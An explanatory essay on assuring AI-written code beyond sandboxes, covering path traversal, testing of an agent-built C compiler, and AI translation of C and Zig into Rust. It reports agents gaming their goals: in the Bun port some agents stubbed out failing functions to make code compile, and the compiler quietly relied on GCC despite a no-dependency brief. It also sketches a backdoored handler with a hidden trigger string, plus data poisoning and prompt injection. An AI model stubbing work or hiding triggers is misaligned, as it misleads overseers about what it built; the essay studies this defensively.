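# Guarantees for AI-written code that do not depend on the agent's sandbox

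## What a sandbox guarantees and what must be asked of the code

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input. Such agents are now ordinary working tools. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used one at work every day. Agents sometimes run code they shouldn't, so security engineers recommend putting them in a sandbox, an isolated environment (a container, a virtual machine or a restricted process) that limits what the programs inside it can reach.

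A sandbox protects the machine where the agent works. Much of the code later runs on other machines, with other data and permissions, and without the sandbox. Anyone who wants assurance there has to place requirements on the code itself.

### What the sandbox limits, and for how long

According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox in Claude Code, its coding agent, uses the operating system to confine each shell command, and every process the command starts, for as long as they run. By default, a command can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. Its network connections must go through a proxy that checks each hostname against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. A command can also read nearly the whole computer by default, including credential files. The agent's own file-editing and web tools run outside the sandbox, which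 is off until the user turns it on.

The sandboxes OpenAI hosts for its customers' agents cover a whole session. Each is a Linux workspace with fixed resources, from one virtual processor and 1 GB of memory to four processors and 16 GB. Outbound network access is on by default, but the customer can turn it off or restrict it to named hosts. OpenAI may delete the workspace after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals. Files the agent saved to the output folder can still be downloaded afterward, so the code can outlive the sandbox.

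Many agents run with no such limits. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code comparison of eleven coding agents, found no operating-system isolation in one of them, OpenCode, which relies on permission rules. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper by the developers of a sandbox for Macs, reports on anecdotal evidence that most people who use coding agents run no sandbox.

Even a well-configured sandbox provides only a narrow guarantee. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a textbook-style chapter, describes a sandbox as "an enforceable contract around one execution". That contract doesn't cover the next execution, on another machine. The sandbox also usually has to let the agent change the project's source code. Anthropic warns in its comparison of isolation methods that if the project directory is writable, the agent can still modify the code in it, however strong the isolation is.

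### Code that acts and code that ships

Agents write some code in order to act, such as a shell command that renames files or a script that totals a spreadsheet or updates a customer database. This code runs at once, often only once, inside whatever boundary surrounds the agent, so a sandbox is a sensible first defence. But the sandbox doesn't protect systems the agent has permission to change, such as a live database whose password the script holds. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends mandatory human approval for actions whose consequences can reach past the sandbox.

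The agent hands other code over to the developer. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes the usual process for Codex, its coding agent. Codex creates a container, copies the project into it and, by default, switches off internet access before the agent starts work. The agent edits files and runs checks in a loop, then shows the developer a diff, a list of the changed lines, which the developer can propose for merging. The code may then run for years on servers the agent never had access to. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, agent-generated code can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment, so moving the code changes what it can access even if the code itself stays the same.

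Researchers treat both kinds as pressing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work by importance. Research on generating more secure code came fifth. Formal verification of security properties, described there as a way to prevent specific dangerous AI actions, came ninth.

### A download handler

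Suppose a developer asks an agent, working in a container with no network, for a web endpoint through which customers can download reports. The agent writes this, in Python with the Flask web framework:

```python
@app.get("/download")
def download():
    name = request.args["name"]
    return send_file(f"/srv/files/{name}")
```

The agent starts the server inside the container, requests `q3.pdf`, gets the right bytes back and runs the project's tests, which pass. The developer merges the change.

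The production server has a second directory, `/srv/invoices`, next to `/srv/files`. When a visitor requests the file name `../invoices/4471.pdf`, the operating system reads `..` as "one directory up", so the path `/srv/files/../invoices/4471.pdf` leads to `/srv/invoices/4471.pdf` and the handler sends the visitor a stranger's invoice. This happens even though every limit the sandbox imposed held. In the container, the same request would have produced an error because there were no invoices there, and nobody outside could have sent it anyway.

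Security engineers know this flaw as path traversal. CIRCL, a Luxembourg computer-security centre, lists 14,518 vulnerabilities of this type. One from March 2026 concerns OpenDeck, a Linux program for controlling a desktop keypad, whose built-in file service could return files from outside the plugin directory when a request contained `../`. AI models write the bug too. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, asked seven AI tools, mostly of the 2024 generation, for small Python programs, including an image endpoint much like the handler above. Google's Gemini inserted the user's file name into the path, while IBM's watsonx used Flask's `send_from_directory`, which serves only files inside the directory it is given.

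### Four properties

*Functional correctness* means that the program's outputs and changes of state are the ones its specification requires, for every permitted input. The handler satisfies the specification "for the name of any report in `/srv/files`, return that report's bytes". It fails if the specification also requires an error for every other name. So whether the leak counts as a correctness bug depends on what the specification says about those other names.

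*Memory safety* means that a program reads and writes memory only in objects that it may use and has not freed. Python code has this property as long as the interpreter does. In C the programmer has to ensure it, and may neglect other concerns while doing so. *SecPI* (2026) describes a model, QwQ 32B, that wrote a file reader in C. Its visible reasoning dealt only with memory management, such as how to return an empty string safely, and it never checked whether the file name stayed inside the directory.

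*Bounded effects* means that the program can act on files, networks, devices and other processes only in ways stated in advance. For the handler, a reasonable statement would be that it reads files beneath `/srv/files`, writes none, starts no process and opens no outgoing connection. The invoice request violates this property.

*Auditability* means that someone other than the author can find out where the code came from and what checks it went through, and can repeat those checks. As a small example, *MuninAI* (2026) describes an agent system for research groups that labels each piece of code it delivers as executed, compiled or linted (scanned for suspicious patterns), so that a scientist who receives an R script can tell whether anyone has run it.

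Any of the four can hold without the rest. The Python handler is memory-safe and meets its narrow specification, but its effects are unbounded. A handler that answers every request with an empty page has bounded effects but is useless. A C version that frees its path buffer and then reads it again is not memory-safe, but with a given compiler it may return the right bytes every time. The leaking handler can be auditable, with a complete record of its model, prompt and test results, and tests that pass for everyone who repeats them. A faultless handler can also have no record.

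Memory safety and bounded effects are separate properties, but a guarantee of bounded effects can depend on memory safety. In C, an attacker who exploits a memory error can sometimes take over the running program, and then no conclusion drawn from the source code about which files it opens is reliable. A guarantee of bounded effects for C code therefore needs either memory safety or enforcement from outside the process.

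### What a guarantee is made of

Each guarantee has three parts. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, written separately from the program. For the handler's file access, with $D$ standing for the directory `/srv/files`, it could be

$$\forall n\ \ \forall p \in \mathrm{opened}(n):\ \mathrm{real}(p) \text{ lies beneath } D$$

This means that, whatever name $n$ a visitor sends, every path $p$ the handler opens while answering leads to a location under $D$ after the operating system follows every `..` and symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location).

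A checker comes next, which may be a person, a test suite, a compiler or a proof checker (a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules). Khachaturov's Cambridge lecture course, *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools* (2026), ranks these from weakest to strongest. Code review varies in reliability, and tests are reliable for the paths they exercise. Type systems, which reject whole classes of program at compile time, are stronger. Mathematical proof is the strongest and takes by far the most effort.

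The third part is the trusted base, everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the handler, this includes the Python interpreter, Flask, the operating system's handling of paths, the hardware and the checker. It can also include assumptions that are easy to miss. After additional training, the model in *SecPI* wrote a better C file reader, which resolves the directory and the requested path to their real locations and opens the file only if it is inside the directory. The check is sound as long as nobody replaces the file with a symbolic link between the check and the opening. Linux's `openat2` system call lets a program have the kernel apply the restriction while it resolves the path, which closes the gap and adds the kernel's implementation to the trusted base.

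Of the three parts, the specification is the one most often missing. Khachaturov points out that a proof shows only that code matches its specification, not that the specification is right. AI-written code frequently has no specification to match. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) starts from the premise that when the human states no security requirement, the code ships with the generator's default. An experiment in Farinha's *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) suggests how much stating requirements matters. Farinha had Claude Code write 59 small Python programs, with and without access to a catalogue of security requirements. The programs passed 30 of 34 path-traversal tests with the catalogue and 16 without it. Since the model was the same, it evidently knew how to write the check but had not inferred that one was wanted.

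That result calls for caution. A language model judged the tests, and Farinha wrote the manual behind the catalogue. On a second benchmark, which ran real exploits, the stricter code also failed more functional tests, for instance by rejecting a five-character password that the benchmark used, and the number of programs both correct and secure did not rise significantly. Stating the security requirement helps with security but does not settle what the rest of the specification should be.

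### Checks before the code runs and checks while it runs

An admission check examines code once, before it runs, while a run-time check examines each action as the code performs it. Claude Code uses both for the commands it runs. It first checks a command's text against permission rules, and the operating system then enforces the sandbox boundary on the running process. According to Anthropic, the boundary therefore holds even when an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

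A good admission check covers every future run, on any machine that matches its assumptions, but it can use only what can be known from the code. A run-time check has the actual file name and directory, but it acts late. *LACUNA* (2026), which concerns programs that agents write to act, argues that a sandbox can stop a script halfway and leave the surrounding state inconsistent, for example with records deleted from one database and not yet written to the other. Its own method rejects the whole program before the first step. For the download handler, a late refusal does almost no harm, since one visitor gets an error page. Programmers can also rule out path traversal by proof before deployment, and for some software there is a serious argument for checking only at run time.

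The location of the run-time check matters more for code that moves. A check inside the handler, as with `send_from_directory`, moves with the handler, but somebody has to rebuild a sandbox check on the production server.

The agent's successful request for `q3.pdf` was also a check, but a very weak one, because it covered one input in one environment. *MuninAI* states that running code verifies that it runs without error, not that its result is correct. Tests that try to attack the program are stronger. Sun and colleagues tested backends for path traversal with raw, URL-encoded, double-encoded and backslashed names, as well as absolute paths. They also planted a marker file outside the permitted directory so that they could detect a successful escape. Without such a file, a test in the agent's container that requests `../invoices/4471.pdf` would pass even if the code were vulnerable, because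 the container has no invoice to leak. Sun and colleagues observe that a successful exploit proves a vulnerability, but that a test suite cannot cover all malicious inputs, so code that passes every test may still be vulnerable.

AI-written code that works is often insecure. In 2025 *BaxBench*, a benchmark of AI-written web backends, reported successful exploits against around half of the programs that passed its functional tests. Newer agents do better, but some of their working code can still be exploited. In Farinha's run on the same benchmark, Claude Code, given no security instructions, wrote 23 working backends in one framework, and 16 of them resisted every exploit. Results look worse for larger projects. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that most functionally correct agent solutions were insecure on SusVibes, a benchmark that draws its tasks from real repositories.

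### Honest mistakes and hostile generators

How strong a check needs to be depends on what one assumes about the generator. The milder assumption is that it makes honest mistakes. Sun and colleagues showed that surrounding code can lead agents into such mistakes. They removed a security-critical stretch of code from real C and C++ projects, asked agents to fill it in, and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known memory bug in 91% of attempts when the neighbouring code was safe and in 42% when it was not. The three agents asked to review their own vulnerable code identified the specific bug about 70% of the time, but no agent warned of it unprompted in more than 12% of cases. Fairly modest checks catch many honest mistakes, because these are not aimed at the gaps in the checker. Some can still fall into those gaps, as when an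 agent that never thought of `..` in a file path also writes the tests.

The harsher assumption is that the generator may be hostile, which does not require a malicious model. An attacker can poison training data, and Morkonda and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of poisoned data significantly raised the likelihood of vulnerable output. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists this as a risk of letting Codex online, along with the inclusion of malware or vulnerabilities in the result, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents file isolation partly as protection against "a prompt-injected Claude". Someone could also compromise the company that provides the model.

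A hostile generator could write a download handler that rejects any file name containing `..` unless the name also contains one particular twenty-character string. No ordinary test suite would find that. A check that covers all inputs would, provided that someone else wrote the specification and the generator cannot edit the checker's settings. Otherwise the generator is part of the trusted base, and the guarantee holds only if the generator is not hostile.

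Under either assumption, a guarantee is portable only if its requirement can be written and checked without reference to the isolation around the code. "Every file the handler opens lies beneath $D$" meets this condition because checking it requires no knowledge of the container or network. "The handler never reveals private data" cannot be checked this way, since which files are private depends on the server. If an administrator copies the invoices into `/srv/files`, a handler that provably stays inside that directory will serve them to anyone who requests them.

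## Testing: a C compiler written by Claude agents

In February 2026 Anthropic published a C compiler that a team of its Claude agents had written in two weeks. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Other people use it to build their own programs, so a mistake in it can spread to all of them. The agents had only tests to work toward, with no proof of correctness. Compiler specialists outside the company then tested the result much more thoroughly, so the case shows fairly well how far testing can go.

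### Building against tests

Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the experiment, describes it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked simultaneously on a shared repository, each in its own container without internet access. A short script restarted an agent whenever it finished a task. After nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in fees, the repository held about 100,000 lines of Rust.

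Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the setup around the agents, because he reasoned that an agent left alone will solve the problem the tests define, even if it's the wrong one. The first tests were existing compiler suites, including the "torture" suite of GCC, a free C compiler. These suites contain many independent programs, so each agent could pick a different failing one. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent moved on to a different open-source project, such as the database SQLite.

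This scheme broke down on the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini then used GCC as a reference. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the files built by the new compiler were fine. If it didn't, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, which narrowed the search. This let different agents work on different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler had built two particular files together, and finding those took a further search over pairs of files.

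The finished compiler builds a version of Linux that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom. According to Carlini, it builds many projects but not all, and even with every optimization on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with every optimization off. Its assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, and its linker, which joins the pieces, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. Towards the end, new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

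Carlini asked for a compiler written from scratch with no dependencies, but on x86 the agents' compiler depends on GCC to start Linux. An early stage of booting needs 16-bit code that fits in 32 KB. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 KB, so it calls GCC for that stage, which Carlini describes as cheating. Linux still boots, so a test that checks only whether it boots does not detect the dependency.

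### What passing the tests establishes

Functional correctness has a natural statement for a compiler. Write $C(P)$ for the machine code the compiler makes from a program $P$, and $A(P,x)$ for the set of behaviours that the C standard allows $P$ to have on input $x$. (It is a set because the standard leaves some choices to the compiler.) The requirement is that for every valid program and every input

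$$\mathrm{run}(C(P),x)\in A(P,x)$$

A test suite checks the formula for a finite list of programs and inputs instead of all of them. If the compiler passes, the formula holds for that list on the machine that ran the tests. Any broader claim is an inference from tested programs to untested ones. Linux and SQLite are large, demanding programs, so the inference is not weak here, but booting a kernel runs only part of the code the compiler has translated.

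Whether a build succeeds also depends on the machine. *CCC vs GCC*, an independent benchmark of the Claude compiler, includes a kernel build that failed at linking after 42.5 minutes. GCC finished the same job in 73.2 minutes. This failure doesn't contradict Carlini's report of success with one particular setup, but a user who read only "compiles Linux" would have expected the benchmark's build to work.

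Programs that should not compile are another gap. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) compares the two compilers on a series of small programs. On valid programs, the Claude compiler's floating-point results matched GCC's to the last printed digit, and it handled newer language features correctly. GCC gave an error or a warning for all six broken programs in the comparison. The Claude compiler caught two and compiled the other four without an error or warning, including one that passed three arguments to a function that takes two.

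Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a veteran compiler writer, reports the same gap and attributes it to the training data, which consists of source code that compiles and so contains few of the errors a compiler must flag. The tests probably contributed too, because the open-source projects Carlini set as targets are all working software, which a compiler can build correctly without checking types. A freely available test suite covers the rules that the C standard requires compilers to enforce, so this gap would be easy to test for.

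Output tests also can't detect when the compiler skips an optimization, because the compiled programs print the right answers either way. Shape of Code found code in the compiler for computing a repeated expression only once, but a few trials suggested that this optimization never takes place.

### Did the agents hard-code the answers?

The harshest criticism comes from Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, he says the compiler "hard-codes values to satisfy the test suite" and will not generalize. If this were right, the 99% pass rate would provide almost no evidence that the compiler works on other programs.

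De Moura gives no example. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework and whom the essay quotes on other points, had made a milder criticism. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) reviewed the published source and history and called the project a milestone, comparable to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But Lattner also thought several design choices suggested that the compiler had been optimized to pass tests, and expected it to generalize poorly beyond its test suite.

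At worst, "hard-coding" could mean that the compiler recognizes a test program and emits the expected answer. Shape of Code reports no such behavior, after a few hours of reading the source and trying rare features and corner cases from a book on the C standard. A milder form would be built-in copies of the few library declarations that the tests use, in place of the system's header files (the files that declare library functions). The evidence is against this as a general practice. In the comparison with GCC, the Claude compiler expanded the headers of a small program into 3,361 lines, compared with GCC's 855, and most of the extra lines were blank space and line markers.

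One hard-coded list did cause trouble, although it contains directories, not answers. *Fix #1* (figitaki, 2026), a proposed change to the compiler, explains why a five-line "hello world" program failed on recent Linux distributions. The system's `stdio.h` includes other headers that GCC keeps in a directory named after its version number, and the agents had listed only the directories for versions 10 to 14. On a machine with GCC 15, the compiler read `stdio.h`, could not find the next header and stopped with an error. The tests presumably missed this because they ran on machines with one of the listed versions.

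So the agents did write code that fitted their test environment, much as the download handler in the previous section seemed fine in a container with no invoices. This gives de Moura some support, but fitting the test environment is very different from faking results. Whether the compiler generalizes is a separate question, which can be settled by testing it on programs the agents never saw.

### Random programs

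*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a University of Utah tool that produces such programs in bulk by generating random C code. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its global variables. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If they differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote suggests which. This method, called random differential testing, doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance.

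The hard part is generating programs that have only one correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a compiler may do anything. It also leaves 52 kinds of choice to the compiler, such as the order of evaluating a function's arguments. If a random program depended on any of these, two correct compilers could produce programs that behave differently. Csmith therefore analyses each program as it generates it, discards unsafe fragments, and wraps risky arithmetic in run-time checks.

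Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of eleven compilers, including some that engineers routinely used for safety-critical systems. The existing test suites had missed these bugs. Adding random programs to the suites of GCC and LLVM barely increased how much of the compilers' own code the tests executed, yet the random programs still found new bugs, because a test can run a line of code without giving it the input on which it fails.

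Early results for the Claude compiler were poor. Someone reported on the project's issue tracker that it had miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 from a newer generator called YARPGen. For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through ten releases of LLVM, and the share that went wrong ranged from 7.5% in the worst release to 0.0002% in the best.

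Regehr (2026), whose research group built both generators, then ran YARPGen against the compiler in a loop. Each time the loop found a miscompiled program, Regehr used an automatic tool to shrink the program to a few lines. He then had OpenAI's Codex fix the compiler, giving it only the small program and two good compilers to compare against. Most of the bugs were fairly basic mistakes about C. In one, the compiler ignored type conversions when it worked out in advance which way a program would branch. Converting 256 to an 8-bit integer gives 0, which C treats as false, but the compiler could still treat it as 256, which counts as true. Regehr compares such bugs to the mistakes of someone who had not read the C standard carefully.

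After eleven fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen programs in an overnight run produced no miscompilations. Regehr then switched to Csmith, which had broken the original compiler about one time in seven, and another 200,000 or so programs also produced no miscompilations. The Csmith result is more telling because Codex had been fixing failures found by YARPGen and had no chance to tailor its fixes to Csmith's programs. If the agents had built a compiler that could only pass Anthropic's tests, eleven small fixes would hardly have been enough. Regehr likewise notes that the compiler could easily have been too specialized to its test environment to repair, but it wasn't.

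I read this as partly supporting de Moura's charge, because the compiler as published was far from correct, but its design did generalize. Regehr finds the compiler impressive at some level, since many programmers couldn't write one as capable in six months, but he says that to people who work on production compilers it is not even a useful prototype.

### How much a clean run is worth

Suppose a generator's programs trigger a miscompilation with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent programs all pass is $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds roughly $3/n$. Regehr's night of testing covered $n = 200{,}000$ programs, so one can be fairly confident that fewer than about one in 67,000 Csmith programs still triggers a miscompilation.

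The bound applies only to the kind of programs that Csmith writes. In 2011 it generated no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), who introduced YARPGen, recall that Csmith eventually seemed to stop finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, but other techniques then found many more. A generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler. Regehr has no doubt that the Claude compiler has more bugs that neither tool can find.

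The calculation also does not help against a hostile author, who could hide a trigger as rare as the twenty-character string in the previous section. De Moura's general argument, that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit any fixed testing strategy, is strongest here.

### CompCert

De Moura adds that nobody can game a proof. The best evidence on this for compilers is also in the 2011 paper. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time putting it through the same random testing as the other compilers.

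Testing with Csmith found bugs in the middle stages, where optimizations happen, in every compiler tested except CompCert. By early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only one of these compilers in which Csmith could find no wrong code.

Earlier versions of CompCert had bugs in code the proof did not cover. For example, CompCert 1.6 compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to code that returned false, though the expression should always be true because its right-hand side is 0 or 1. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which reads the source text and works out its types. CompCert's main developer responded in part by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

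A second problem, found by random testing, is harder to reconcile with the claim that proofs can't go wrong. For functions with a lot of local data, CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof relied on a formal description of the PowerPC processor that omitted the field's limit. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler would reject such numbers, and it did, so no wrong program came out. Still, the proof was sound only relative to an incomplete description of the processor.

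### Working code that is insecure or unwelcome

Compilers are unusually easy to test because their users mostly want correct output. Correct output is a much smaller part of what users need from web services, which must also be secure. De Moura writes that nearly half of AI-generated code fails basic security tests, and that newer and larger models are not significantly better. The failure rate is close to the *BaxBench* result in the previous section. The claim about newer models looks too pessimistic for current agents, since fewer than a third of Claude Code's working backends were exploited in Farinha's run. That run used one web framework and a small sample, so the true rate could be much higher or lower, but even 30% is far too high for public-facing code.

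A maintainer may also reject code that fixes the reported symptom. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, describes a crash that a user encountered in Vendetect, a plagiarism detector. Claude blamed a recursive function, rewrote it and submitted a detailed change. The crash disappeared, and the explanation seemed plausible to the engineer, who had written the original function. But the program's output was now empty and its unit tests failed. The real cause was a pair of files in the user's repository whose names differed only in capitalization, which the Mac's file system could not tell apart. The existing unit tests caught the faulty fix, which would have passed a check for the crash alone.

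The change that figitaki proposed for the missing header directories had a similar reception. A comment produced with Claude Code approved it and said it needed no tests because it only added file paths. A human reader then noticed that some of the new paths assumed an x86 machine and would fail on ARM. On another user's system, the directory was named `14.3.1`, which matched no entry in the list. Running the compiler on two or three different machines would have revealed both problems.

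These cases show that a change can pass the test suite and still be unacceptable, because the maintainer also cares about machines and uses that no test covers. They don't show how often maintainers reject agents' code.

### The case for testing

Testing takes little human effort, and agents reduce it further. Regehr, who says he is not a Rust programmer, started with a compiler that failed on one random program in seven and ended with one that survived about 400,000, mostly by leaving machines running overnight. An agent can also act directly on a failing test. Codex needed only the few lines of C that triggered the failure. It went wrong once, when the shrunken program contained undefined behaviour and so had no correct output, and Regehr noticed and discarded the work. The drawback is that nobody necessarily understands the repairs, and Regehr could say only that they seemed to work.

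Testing needs no formal specification either. Yang and colleagues point out that verification tools could not catch many compiler bugs because nobody had specified precisely what the faulty step should do. Carlini's agents made substantial progress on their compiler using existing test programs, existing software and GCC.

A test also runs the whole system, including the parts a proof assumes are correct. When a compiled program prints the right number, the parser, the assembler, the linker and the processor have all worked at least once. Several of these are usually in a proof's trusted base. CompCert's front-end bugs were in its trusted base, and Yang and colleagues conclude that verified compilers still need testing.

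But much of this depended on C having a published standard, several mature compilers and decades of accumulated test programs. Carlini and Regehr could nearly always find the right answer by checking another compiler. Most of the software that agents write has no equivalent program to compare it with. For the download handler, someone has to decide what should happen when a visitor requests `../invoices/4471.pdf`, and until they do, no test will report an error.

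## Memory safety: AI translation of C into Rust

Memory safety doesn't depend on what a program is for, so the designers of a programming language can require it of every program and have the compiler check it. Rust is the best-known language for low-level software that does this. Agents can now translate large existing programs into Rust, and the translations then run on other people's machines for years.

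### What the compiler rejects

In C, the programmer decides when to free each block of memory, and nothing stops the program from using an old pointer to it afterward. Rust gives every value exactly one owner, such as a variable, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Passing a value to a function usually moves ownership to the function, and the old name can no longer be used. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the reference can't outlive the value. At any time, a value can have either many read-only references or one reference that allows changes.

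The compiler rejects this program:

```rust
fn main() {
    let report = vec![80, 68, 70];
    let first = &report[0];
    drop(report);
    println!("{first}");
}
```

Here `first` borrows from the list `report`, `drop` takes ownership of the list and frees it, and the last line tries to read the freed memory. The compiler stops with the error "cannot move out of `report` because it is borrowed". The equivalent C program would compile and might print the right number for years.

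The compiler usually can't tell whether an array index is in range, so it adds a run-time check that causes a panic (a controlled stop) if the index is out of range. Rust's memory safety is thus mostly an admission check, plus some run-time checks that are compiled into the program and so are present wherever it runs.

Some code can't follow these rules, for instance when it calls a C library or controls hardware. Rust lets programmers put such code in a block marked `unsafe`. The keyword doesn't switch off the borrowing rules for ordinary references. It allows five extra operations for which the compiler takes the programmer's word:

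- following a raw pointer, a bare address whose owner the compiler does not track
- calling a function marked unsafe, which includes most C functions
- using a global variable that the program can change
- reading a field of a union, where several types share the same bytes
- declaring that a type meets a condition the compiler can't check, such as being safe to share between threads

A mistake in `unsafe` code can corrupt memory that belongs to safe code. A project can ban the `unsafe` keyword from its own code with one line, `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`.

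### Bun: 535,000 lines in eleven days

The best-documented large translation by AI is that of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Like C, Zig leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project in unusual detail, but it is a company's account of its own product, because Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

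Sumner was tired of fixing memory bugs one at a time. In a plan quoted in the Rust forum thread *TWiR quote of the week*, his team estimated that 75 of 108 past bugs would not have compiled in a language with ownership rules and automatic cleanup. Many of those were memory leaks, which waste memory but don't violate memory safety. Rust's automatic cleanup reduces leaks but doesn't rule them out.

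Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Agents then worked out how long each field of each data structure had to stay valid. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 translated all 1,448 files, and two other copies reviewed every change. Under one rule in the guide, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reproduces, agents had to reshape code to satisfy Rust's borrowing rules and could not use raw pointers just to avoid compiler errors.

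Splitting the code into packages exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which became the agents' work queue. Some agents, when asked to get everything compiling, replaced the failing functions with stubs. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. The port took eleven days and about $165,000 in model fees, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

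Bun's test suite was the evidence that the Rust port behaves like the Zig original. The suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests run against both versions. On Linux it made 1.39 million checks, and the port passed on all six platforms before Sumner merged it, with no tests deleted or skipped. Anthropic's guide to such migrations sensibly recommends running the tests on deliberately broken code to confirm that they fail.

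The team has since found and fixed 19 regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` evaluates its argument in every build, while Rust's `debug_assert!` skips it in release builds. One `debug_assert!` contained a call that added a file to the development server's reload list, so reloading worked in debug builds but sometimes broke in release builds.

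Another regression shows the benefit of memory safety. An agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the original used a block size of 2,048. Large projects ran out of room for file names, which made an old off-by-one error from the Zig code reachable. The Rust program panicked, but on macOS and Linux, where the team had compiled the Zig version without bounds checks, the same error would have written past the end of an array.

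### The four percent

About 4% of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are in `unsafe` blocks, and 78% of the blocks are a single line, typically a pointer from C++ or a call into a C library. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated in May before the release, counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay `unsafe`.

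The percentage understates the risk. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes a bug report from the same month about `PathString`, a type that holds a file path. A caller could create one from a buffer, free the buffer and then ask for the path's contents, all in safe Rust. The compiler rejected the same mistake in the program above but accepted it here because an `unsafe` block inside `PathString` returned a reference that was not tied to the buffer's lifetime. The audit's first step is therefore to repair faulty "safe" functions, before reducing the number of `unsafe` blocks.

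Calls into C carry a similar risk. In one draft, an agent's code called libuv, a C library, to close a pipe. Libuv finishes closing later and needs the pipe's memory until then, but Rust's automatic cleanup freed it as soon as the surrounding block ended. The draft compiled cleanly, but a reviewing agent caught the error, which would have caused a use after free and then a double free.

The team released the Rust version as Bun 1.4 (2026) in August, and Claude Code had been using it since June. Sumner reports that it runs 2–5% faster than the Zig version.

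### TRACTOR and the problem of equivalence

Governments have wanted translations like this for some time. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has urged software makers to plan a move to memory-safe languages. DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes its TRACTOR programme in *Translating All C to Rust*. The programme aims to automatically translate old C code into Rust that matches the style of a skilled developer. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results.

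The programme's manager explains the economics in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026). Common advice is to rewrite sensitive parts gradually, but one industry estimate puts the cost of rewriting a billion lines at $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. By comparison, Bun's model fees came to about 31 cents per line of Zig, excluding staff time and later repairs.

Six teams started work in June 2025, and in early 2026 Wallach thought it was too early to name a leader. Intel's team has published the most informative result since then, in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). Its tool gives a language model one function or data structure at a time, and ordinary software chooses what else the model sees. The tool bans `unsafe` from the translation and retries until the code compiles. Older tools such as c2rust translate C mechanically into `unsafe` Rust,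 which adds little safety.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 translated the command-line example of libgit2, a C library for the version-control system Git, from about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust with no `unsafe` blocks. Its tests were deliberately withheld from the model. The result compiled, and `git help` worked, but `git blame` crashed immediately. One cause was that the program compared two objects' addresses instead of their contents. The model had also left several file functions as stubs, which compile without errors. After eight hours of a developer's work and another $6.50 in model fees, `git blame` produced exactly the right output on Git's own repository.

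AI translates smaller programs more successfully. Evaluators chose 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each to exercise memory-sensitive features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 73 translations that passed all their tests, and 75 when given test results as feedback. GPT-5.4 produced 63 without feedback and 70 with it.

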